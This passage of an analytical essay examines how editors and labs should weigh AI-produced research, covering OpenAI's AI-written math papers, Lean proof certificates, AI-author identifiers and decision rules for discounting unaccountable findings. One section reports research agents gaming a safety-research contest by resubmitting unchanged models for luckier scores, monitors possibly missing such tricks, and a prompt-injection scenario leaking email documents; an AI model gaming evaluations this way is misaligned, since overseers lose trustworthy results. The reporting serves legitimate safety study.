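The first serious complaints were about credit. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Stephen Miller alleged that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Another mathematician, Francesco Fournier-Facio, found that the key step in a different proof combined ideas from two earlier papers. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit those papers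 properly, and blamed the company's publicity for making the result sound more novel than it was.

OpenAI changed its announcement's claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. It also promised small updates to the paper and repeated that it took responsibility for the results' correctness. But a correct proof can still use somebody else's idea without credit. The editor should therefore check that the guarantor's promise for the tumour report covers where the data came from and whether the work is original, as well as whether the conclusion is right.

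In October, OpenAI published far more work with a weaker assurance. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems and that the company published the results it judged significant. OpenAI acknowledged that proofs without a formal check might contain errors. According to Prothom Alo, the papers name an AI as their sole author, and the company claims no academic credit for them. Journals forbid listing an AI as an author, but OpenAI put the papers in its own public GitHub repository.

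The repository has rules for revising and citing the papers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI promised quick fixes and that each correction becomes a new version, while the old versions stay public. Researchers should therefore cite the version they used, so readers can tell whether a later correction affects it. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI has also promised better citations of earlier work in future releases.

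Corrections began the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. Journals usually take more than a year to retract a paper. The seventeen manuscripts were 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because few people could have read much of the collection in a day and some of the revisions only clarified conditions. A mathematician who needed a week to understand each manuscript would take nearly 14 years to read all 722.

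OpenAI has done less to let outsiders question the work. It released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups of related results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, it published neither the instructions it gave the model nor the computing time for each problem. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one instruction to one agent. Readers can check the proofs without the company's help, but not its account of how the model found them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results.

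OpenAI risks its reputation when it publishes a wrong result, and sometimes its employees risk theirs too. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Kevin Weil, a manager at the company, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. The mathematician who runs the website that listed the problems explained that the model had only found existing solutions he had missed. The head of a rival laboratory called the episode embarrassing. The researchers who had made the claim admitted their mistake, and most of the posts disappeared.

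That penalty fell on people whose names were on the claim. When a company publishes hundreds of papers with no human names, readers may never learn who decided to release a wrong one.

OpenAI also chose the problems, ran the model and published the results itself. In the editor's case, the developer may have sold the system to an operator and never seen the tumour report. She can't assume that a company's promise about its own papers covers its customers' papers.

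### Experts who decline to certify

AI companies can also ask outside experts to examine their results. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) formed in September 2026 after OpenAI approached mathematicians. The Institute for Advanced Study hosts the group, which works independently of OpenAI. In its first recommendations, the group asked AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, instructions and computing costs, and not to use mathematics as marketing.

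OpenAI consulted AGMAI about the October release, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group said its involvement did not validate the results. AGMAI had advised the company on how to publish, and an editor would be wrong to treat that advice as approval of the proofs.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and brought in expert groups for two of them. One result was a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that no algorithm can solve a standard logic problem much faster than by trying nearly every possibility. Hundreds of papers depend on the conjecture. Two of the computer scientists who proposed it, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, agreed to organise a review with Ryan Williams of MIT.

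The reviewers wrote in an open letter that their participation should not count as certification. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, they asked for all the raw data, and OpenAI agreed to publish it and fund a conference. Williams said the reviewers received no pay and signed no confidentiality agreement, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. This makes them more credible as critics, since they can say publicly what they find. But they haven't promised to correct the paper or accept blame if it is wrong.

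A person or institution that answers for an AI system can't supply everything a human author could. Impagliazzo would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Even experts who have studied every step of the proof may never learn why the model tried that approach.

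OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a precise mathematical sense. The 1,147-page proof went to a group of five led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the group initially kept the proof private because they first wanted to be convinced it was correct.

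On 10 November, they said they were satisfied. They had checked that the computer-readable version of the result matched the problem, but did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. That is consistent with Resnik's principle if they were vouching only for the match.

Even the proof's match to the official problem is in dispute. Peter Woit, a persistent critic of the project, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the official problem doesn't accept the weak kind of existence proof OpenAI produced unless the proof also establishes further properties. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a "very important milestone", but that praise doesn't settle Woit's objection.

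After public criticism, the physicists released the rest of the material. Woit complains in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that they left misleading claims unchallenged for a month and that no physicist's name appears on the manuscript. The physicists replied that they had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. Waiting can prevent a false result from spreading, but it doesn't help if the company has already announced the result and critics can't see the proof.

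The day before OpenAI's announcement, AGMAI had recommended against choosing experts in advance. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists AGMAI's concerns as unequal access, biased selection and "borrowed reputation". Borrowed reputation is a problem even when the experts are honest. Readers may trust a paper more because Gross is involved, although his group has said exactly how little it is vouching for. AGMAI would rather companies publish in scientific repositories they don't control, provide formal proofs and explain how they chose the problems. It also wants funding for experts to study the results.

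If the AI system's operator tells the editor that a famous oncologist has reviewed the tumour report, the editor should ask the oncologist what the review covered. An oncologist who read only the text can judge whether the conclusion is plausible, but would need to examine the readings to tell whether it still holds when the three missing dishes are included.

### What a Lean certificate guarantees

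The physicists could accept a proof they didn't fully understand because the proof assistant Lean had checked a version of it written in Lean's own programming language. If Lean accepts a complete proof, with no gaps or extra assumptions, readers have very strong grounds to believe the formal statement.

With Lean, as with any proof assistant, someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one in the paper. Lean also can't show that a result is new or important. Many results have no formal version. Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October collection had one.

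A less obvious gap lies between the formal proof and the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show it with a simple example. Suppose someone wants to prove that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. The right factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the difference matters: at *x* = 0 the wrong version gives −1 and the right one gives 1. The model found the correct factors and produced a valid Lean proof. The theorem was true and the certificate was sound, but the proof that the user had written was still wrong.

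This happens because an AI system making such translations uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it. That test doesn't reward the system for keeping the original argument. If the written proof contains an error that can't be translated, the system has to prove the theorem another way.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean code and found two mismatches. The first concerns a lemma, an intermediate result, that uses the smoothness of an input function to control the smoothness of an output function. In the paper, controlling the first *m* derivatives of the output requires bounds on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the code requires *m* + 5. For *m* = 2, that means seven derivatives instead of six, so the code proves a weaker result than the one in the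 paper.

The second mismatch is in a limit on the effect of pressure at one stage of the proof. The paper's limit depends on the size of the difference between two possible flows. The code's limit also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and the code uses a different argument to reach it. Neither limit can simply replace the other.

Bastounis and colleagues say that the code shows the theorem to be correct but gives no assurance about the paper's intermediate results and arguments, which need ordinary peer review. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

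How much this matters depends on what a reader wants from the paper. A mathematician who uses only the final theorem can rely on the certificate, provided the formal theorem is the right one. One who uses the lemma in another problem can't, because Lean checked a version that needs an extra derivative. If she knows about only six derivatives of her input, she has to check the paper's argument herself.

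OpenAI's claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis has a similar gap. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean proof confirms a slightly slower algorithm than the paper describes. The slower algorithm is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Anyone quoting the algorithm's speed should use the figure that Lean confirmed.

Bastounis and colleagues describe checking for such gaps by hand as delicate and very time-consuming, although GPT-6 Astra identified each mismatch in under four minutes once they told it what they suspected. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity that might arise when translating mathematics. This result concerns the hardest possible cases, and people can still compare a particular paper with its code.

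No certificate of this kind could settle the tumour report, because a proof assistant can't check what happened in the dishes. The nearest equivalent is for another laboratory to repeat the experiment. Suppose that laboratory would report a slowing for 81% of compounds that work and 3% of those that don't, and that its errors are independent of the AI system's. If it also reports a slowing, the odds that the compound works rise from 9:1 to 243:1, a probability of about 99.6%. The editor would then need a guarantor much less to persuade her that the result is true, though she might still want one to deal with later complaints.

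### An identifier that leads to the operator

A guarantor is useful only if readers can find them. *Project Rachel* (Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal, 2026) shows how easily an AI author can appear to be a person. The three researchers created an academic identity called Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar", and used AI to write more than ten papers under that name in 2025. They put the papers on an ordinary web server, because journals and preprint servers don't accept AI authors, and set up a Google Scholar profile.

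A student cited one of the papers in a bachelor's thesis. An editor at the journal PeerJ Computer Science invited Rachel So to review a manuscript, apparently without realising that no such person existed, and the researchers declined. Every paper included a standard statement that Rachel So was an AI scientist, but this wasn't obvious from the Google Scholar profile or a citation. The statement also didn't identify who ran the project.

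One citation and one invitation are little evidence about academic publishing in general. But they do show that someone who sees only an author's profile may miss a disclosure made inside the paper. A reader who found a mistake might have written to Rachel So and waited for a reply, not knowing that she didn't exist.

Two of the three researchers have proposed a remedy. Most scientists can already register for an ORCID, a permanent number that links them to their publications. Vidal and Monperrus (2026) describe a similar identifier for AI authors in *AICID* and have built an early prototype. To register an AI author, a person would have to log in with their own ORCID. A public record would then name that person as the operator and list the model, its version and the registration date.

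Publishers would include the identifier in the article data they send to databases. If the editor later discovered that the AI system had invented its readings, she could use the identifier to find the operator and ask for the log. Journals could also use the identifier to enforce their own rules, for instance by rejecting papers from AI authors or sending them for extra review.

Under the proposal, the operator decides whether a new version of the model needs a new identifier. If an operator replaces one model with another and keeps the same identifier, an editor tracing a fault in the old model will find papers from both. Editors should therefore still print the exact model version in each paper. The proposal also depends on honest registration. Vidal and Monperrus cite a case in which an AI-generated article appeared under a real researcher's name without his knowledge, and whoever did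 that would have had no reason to register.

Even an honest operator may be unable to explain the work. An identifier gives the editor somewhere to send her question about the dishes, but it can't make the person who receives it understand the experiment. For the tumour report, she would do best with a certifying author who has studied the log and was free to refuse, backed by an institution that will keep the records. The other substitutes restore less:

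| Substitute | Answerability | Sanction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying author who has studied the log and could refuse to sign | Strong for whatever they checked | Yes, and it gives them a reason to check | Yes, while they can be reached; an institution can take over later |
| Signatory without understanding or control | Can only pass questions on | Yes, but the blame falls on someone who couldn't prevent the error | Can ask for a retraction, but may not know that one is needed |
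| Developer that publishes its own system's results | Holds the records, but may not release them | Some, though one error costs a large company little | Can be very fast, as with OpenAI's October revisions |
| Expert group that declines to certify | Can explain the parts it has studied | Little, because it hasn't vouched for the whole | Can report errors, but the publisher has to fix them |
| Lean certificate | Settles whether the formal theorem follows, but not whether the written proof works | None | None, though the formal theorem is much less likely to need it |
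| AICID | None by itself, but leads to the operator | Shows who might bear it | Gives complaints an address, if the operator still responds |

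## Set the form and size of the discount

If the AI system's report still has no guarantor, the editor can discount it in four ways. She can believe the finding less, require more checks before anyone relies on it, restrict what people may use it for, or give less credit to the people who submitted it. A good reason for one of these may not justify the others.

### Match the discount to the reason

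Only a statistical reason, such as a higher error rate for new classes of compound, justifies lower credence. Missing accountability is not such a reason once the editor knows the error rate.

More checking can make sense even at 90%. If nobody can explain the three missing dishes, a repeat by an outside laboratory can replace some of the evidence that a good answer would have given her. Knowing that an AI system did the work can also show a referee where to look. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a March 2026 mailing-list discussion among computer scientists, Fonseca (2026) asked whether reviewers would trust a paper less if it acknowledged that language models had written the code, analysed the experiments and produced the text. He thought it should make no difference, and that AI might even deserve extra trust where it lets authors supply machine-checked proofs. Another contributor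 answered that language models and people make different kinds of mistakes, so a reviewer who can't check everything should concentrate on the parts most likely to be wrong. That is a good reason to check different things, but it doesn't imply that AI-produced work contains more mistakes.

Restricting how a result is used makes sense when a mistake would do serious harm or take years to correct, or when nobody considered the inductive risk. For example, a journal could print the tumour result only as a lead for other laboratories.

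Credit depends on who did the intellectual work. Woit argues in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians who use AI agents should have to explain exactly how they used them, as experimental scientists describe their apparatus. The community could then treat a result differently if it was obtained just by telling an agent to solve the problem. How a result was obtained could matter a great deal to a hiring committee, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too much for anyone to read, and that the organisation behind Lean had "full confidence" in it after running the checker. Mathematicians can disagree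 about how much credit Alpöge deserves and still rely on the theorem.

| What the editor has learned | Discount it justifies |
|---|---|
| The source is wrong more often about this kind of claim | Lower credence |
| The author could have explained the missing dishes and didn't | Lower credence, and more checking |
| Nobody is available to explain them | More checking |
| Several supporting reports came from the same system | More checking, by someone who doesn't use that system |
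| Nobody would correct a mistake for years | Narrower use |
| The person who signed did little of the work | Less credit for that person |
| A referee dislikes AI-produced research | None |

### When to act on a finding that could be wrong

Accountability enters the earlier rule for acting on a finding through the loss, because someone who answers questions and corrects mistakes can limit the damage. A finding is worth using if

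*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L* × (1 − *r*)

where *p* is the probability that the finding is true, *G* is the gain from using it if it is true, *L* is the loss if it is false, and *r* is the share of that loss that people recover because somebody answers and corrects.

Suppose the head of a drug laboratory has read both of the paired reports and could start a project on either compound. If the compound works, he gains $100,000 after costs. If it doesn't, he loses $1.2 million. In units of $100,000, *G* is 1 and *L* is 12. He gives each report a 90% chance of being right.

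If the university team is wrong, he expects it to answer his staff's questions and confirm the mistake in time to save half the money, so *r* is 0.5. If the AI system's report is wrong, his staff would have nobody to ask and would probably spend months looking for a fault in their own work, so he expects to save only 10%.

| | University team's report | AI system's report |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
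| Expected loss | 0.1 × 12 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.1 × 12 × 0.9 = 1.08 |
| Start the project? | Yes | No |

So he can reasonably use one report and not the other, even though he thinks both are equally likely to be true. Rearranging the rule gives the probability he needs:

*p* > *L* × (1 − *r*) / (*G* + *L* × (1 − *r*))

This comes to about 85.7% for the team's report and 91.5% for the AI system's. The discount therefore raises the probability he requires by about six percentage points and leaves the probability he assigns at 90%.

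The discount for AI-produced research depends on the stakes, so six points isn't a standard figure. If the loss were equal to the gain, he would need a credence of 33% for the team's report and 47% for the AI system's, and would use both. If the loss were 49 times the gain, as for the doctor in the earlier example, the thresholds would be about 96% and 98%, and he should use neither. At a credence of 90%, the difference between these values of *r* changes the decision only if the loss is between 10 and 18 times the gain.

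Estimating *r* is difficult, but he may not need an exact figure. With a loss of 12, the AI system's report passes if *r* exceeds 0.25. He might reasonably expect to save more than a quarter of the money if the operator archived the complete log and agreed to pay someone to investigate complaints. He may also have been too generous to the team, since most authors asked for data don't supply what the researchers need. If he expected to save only 20% with the team's help, its report would fail too (0.9 against 0.96).

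Some losses can't be recovered. If a patient dies because a doctor relied on a false result, a prompt apology and retraction may save the next patient, but *r* is zero for the one who died, whoever wrote the report. Punishing the author raises *r* only if the punishment includes compensation or stops further harm.

The rule also shows what goes wrong if he applies the discount twice. Suppose he lowers *p* to 80% because nobody is accountable, and the operator then finds a guarantor who raises *r* to 0.5. The report would still fail, with an expected gain of 0.8 and an expected loss of 1.2, so he would be rejecting it for a problem the guarantor had already solved.

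### What a replication is worth

The laboratory head could instead pay another laboratory to repeat the experiment. Suppose such a repeat succeeds for 90% of true findings and 20% of false ones. Out of 1,000 reports like the AI system's, 900 are true and 100 are false, so 810 true reports and 20 false ones would pass. A report that passes therefore has a 97.6% chance of being right (810 out of 830), which is above the 91.5% he needs. He can then start the project even though nobody is accountable for the original report.

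If the repeat fails, the chance that the compound works drops to 53% (90 out of 170). That is too low for him to use the report even if it came from the university team.

He can also work out how much to pay for a repeat. Without one, he wouldn't use the AI system's report, so it is worth nothing to him. With one, he would use the report only if the repeat succeeded. His average gain would be $81,000 and his average loss $21,600, so the repeat is worth up to $59,400. The team's report is worth $30,000 without a repeat and $69,000 with one, so repeating the team's work is worth up to $39,000.

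If a repeat costs $50,000, he should pay to repeat the experiment in the AI system's report but not the one in the team's. At $30,000 he should pay to repeat both. This calculation leaves out the value of the time lost by waiting and assumes that the second laboratory works independently. Asking the same AI system to run the experiment again would be worth less, because its errors are correlated between runs.

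### A safety fix that AI agents invented

Developers face the same decision when AI systems do research on AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the study mentioned earlier by Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, AI agents competed with 28 human researchers. People designed the study and signed the paper, so it has accountable authors. But the agents invented the training methods, so each method, or "fix", is a piece of AI-produced research that a developer might want to use.

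The study covered ten faults in language models, including deception and "prompt injection", in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before each attempt, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. AI monitors checked the code for rule-breaking and compared it with the description. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

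Those are useful substitutes for questioning an author. An agent that must commit to an explanation in advance can't invent one to suit the result, and the unseen test is rather like a partial replication. There are still statistical reasons for caution. The agents' best score for each fault was the highest of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated it. The monitors also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. The paper reports no methods from those 39 attempts, but the count excludes any cheating the monitors missed. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents and also confirmed the cases of cheating, so it may have missed tricks it would use itself.

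A developer that adopts a fix also assumes that it will keep working when people use the model. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues say that their tests are only proxies for behaviour in use. They didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that a fix could damage abilities they didn't measure. If a developer is 95% sure that the improvement on the tests is real, and 80% sure that a real improvement would carry over to everyday use, it should be only 76% sure that the fix will work for its customers. It should be equally cautious about a human-invented fix that did as well on the same tests.

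The choice of *L* depends on who bears the loss if the fix fails. Suppose a developer uses a fix for prompt injection in an assistant that reads people's email, and an attacker gets the assistant to forward private documents. The researchers may have to correct their paper, and the developer may lose customers. The people whose documents leaked lose the most, though they had no part in the decision to use the fix. The developer can quickly withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, which protects other users, but it can't make the documents private again. If it released the model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the copies either.

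Suppose the developer has collected enough further evidence to be 90% sure that the fix works in use. If it releases the model and the fix works, it gains 1. If the fix fails, it loses 2 and its users lose 10, and it can recover only 10% of either loss. Counting only its own losses, it should release the model, because its expected gain of 0.9 exceeds its expected loss of 0.18. Counting its users' losses too, it shouldn't, because the expected loss rises to 1.08. An accountable developer would have to answer to its users for their losses, but one that nobody can hold accountable may leave those losses out of the calculation.

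*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a worse possibility, in which the results of automated safety research look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Unnoticed errors don't get corrected, so *r* would be close to zero even if a careful scientist had signed the paper. The argument is about tasks that people find hard to supervise, so it casts less doubt on scores from an established test for deception than on the assumption that those scores predict how a model will behave in use.

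A cautious developer could have outsiders test the model on new scenarios after all other training is complete. It could then give a limited group access to the model on its own servers, where it can still withdraw it, before letting anyone download a copy. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding ways to improve the behaviour of an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues caution that the result covers only ten faults and not the model's overall safety. It supports using such fixes alongside a developer's normal training, but not in place of it.

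### Reactions to an AI label

People may also penalise work because they dislike the idea that AI produced it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, studied how disclosing AI use affects trust in the person who discloses it. Their summary, *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

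Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory didn't prevent the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller loss among people who thought AI was accurate, which suggests that the risk of mistakes wasn't the only reason trust fell. They explain the effect by legitimacy, meaning that people see using AI as a less proper way to do the job.

The editor can't assume that her referees would react as strongly. The experiments measured trust in a person, and a student may fairly feel short-changed by a professor who didn't read an essay, even if the grade was right. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which examined how much detail news readers got about the AI's role, found that some AI disclosures didn't create this trade-off between transparency and trust. Journalism and design are also very different from a table of growth rates.

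To measure the effect on research, someone could give the same paper to two groups of referees, tell only one group that an AI system produced it, and tell both that such papers are wrong 10% of the time whoever writes them. Each referee would estimate the chance that the main result is true and say which records they wanted to see. If the referees told about the AI system gave lower estimates, that would be a provenance penalty on credence. If they gave the same estimates but asked for more of the AI system's log, their caution might be reasonable. If referees gave only a score out of ten, the experiment couldn't distinguish these two responses.

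Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises a referee who suspects improper AI use to pause the review, because the suspicion may unfairly lower their opinion of the paper. It also notes that the referee may be mistaken, or that the author may have disclosed the AI use and followed the journal's rules.

The editor could go further and split the task between two referees. One could judge the tumour experiment without knowing who did it, as long as the methods section doesn't reveal that. The other, who would know, could decide which parts of the log to examine. This would protect the estimate of *p* from prejudice while still using what people know about AI systems' typical mistakes.

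### Why authors hide their use of AI

Penalizing disclosed AI use gives authors a reason not to disclose it. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* cites a 2025 survey of 5,000 researchers in which 17% of mid-career respondents admitted to having AI draft a section of a paper without disclosing it, and 47% were willing to do so. Drafting a section is much less than producing a whole study, so the survey can't show how much AI-produced research people pass off as their own. But it suggests that many researchers don't treat disclosure as an obligation.

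In an article that the University of Arizona republished, Schilke and Reimann say their findings suggest that people who hide their AI use and are later exposed lose more trust than people who disclose it at the start. Whether hiding it is worth the risk depends on how likely exposure is.

Suppose the editor prints 60% of the reports she believes came from human teams, but only 30% of those that disclose an AI system as the main author. If she detects and rejects one in ten concealed AI reports, an operator who hides the system's role has a 54% chance of publication, compared with 30% for one who discloses it. Unless exposure brought a further penalty, she would have to detect more than half of the concealed reports to make disclosure the better choice.

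The concealed reports would do more damage than the disclosed ones she turned away. She wouldn't know which model version to print in the paper, so nobody could recall the report if that version proved faulty. She might count two reports from the same system as independent support for each other. The AI system's mistakes would also end up in the human team's error record, which would make later comparisons between the system and the team less accurate.

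She can remove most of the incentive by asking every source for the same records and penalizing only people who lie about how they did the work. An operator with a complete log would then lose nothing by being honest, while one with no log would have trouble getting the report printed under any name.

### Who pays for the checking

The head of the drug laboratory would pay for a replication because he expects to profit from it. Referees usually get nothing for finding a mistake, and AI has made it much easier to send them papers. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, served on the committee that chose papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. He writes in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that the conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. He considered at least 12 of the 42 papers in his pile poor and heavily reliant on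 AI.

He could dismiss half of those 12 without sending them to other reviewers, but the rest were harder to spot. One got positive scores from experts who had read its polished first few pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. The conference's rules didn't require the committee to read past the first ten pages. In another case, the authors admitted that they had never read their own paper. They were testing whether AI-written papers could get past referees and planned to use the referees' comments to train their system.

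The submissions Kretschmer received weren't a random sample, and he judged their quality himself. They were anonymous, so he couldn't tell who had written them. But similar complaints come from other fields. ScienceAlert reports that the journal Organization Science found a dramatic rise in submissions and a fall in their quality since the release of ChatGPT.

Suppose an author can generate a plausible but unchecked proof in ten minutes, a referee needs eight hours to find what is wrong with it, and one in twenty such proofs is accepted. The author can expect one acceptance for every 200 minutes of work and has no reason to stop, while referees spend 160 hours on the twenty papers. The organisers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, object to AI-generated submissions partly because authors who submit such text leave reviewers to verify it.

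SODA required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer says the rule was too vague to work. Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few who followed it gave enough detail to help a reviewer. He wants journals and conferences to demand detailed disclosures, and he begins his own essay by listing the tasks he used GPT-5.6 Sol for. Unlike "We used AI tools," a statement that an AI system wrote the third proof and that no author has checked it would save a referee hours.

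arXiv has tried to limit the volume instead, with its cap of two new papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that the few authors who send in many poor papers can delay other people's good ones by days or weeks.

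The cap applies whether or not an author used AI, so it doesn't penalize papers for their provenance. It's also a blunt way to save moderators' time, because an author with three papers has to wait whether they are excellent or bad. Avasthi (2026) complains that the number of available volunteers now determines how much science enters the record, and points out that rejected papers count towards the cap. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the cap applies only to whoever submits a paper, so a team of ten co-authors could get around it and submit twenty papers a month.

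bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine, have so far avoided a flood on that scale. Their parent organisation set out its policy on 20 October in openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026). Every author must be a human being whose identity the servers can verify, and must belong to an organisation that they can contact about suspected fraud or misconduct. Authors may use AI, but they have to review the work, stand behind it and contribute to interpreting it. If staff find signs that nobody did, such as large numbers of invented references, they may examine the paper more closely or decline it. They can also limit how often some authors submit. Automated tools help with screening, but people make the final decision and authors can appeal.

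This policy responds to carelessness and leaves responsible AI use alone. Requiring an organisation should raise *r* in the decision rule, because somebody will still be there to receive a complaint after the author has left. But the requirement doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain the three missing dishes, and it excludes a careful researcher with no institution, even one who has published every reading.

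In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, Hahnel (2026) would rather let people publish freely and make clear how much checking each contribution has had. He also wants to reward people who replicate, correct and synthesise other people's work, and to have AI tools help authors check their papers before anyone else has to. A note on the tumour report that an outside laboratory had repeated the experiment would help readers estimate *p* far more than a note only that an AI system wrote the report.

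Somebody still has to pay for the repeat. If ten laboratories are interested in the compound, each would prefer that another lab spend the $50,000. The editor can solve this by making the operator pay before she prints the report, since the operator benefits from publication and saved money by running the system without supervision. The editor should choose the laboratory herself and have it agree in advance to publish the result even if the compound fails.
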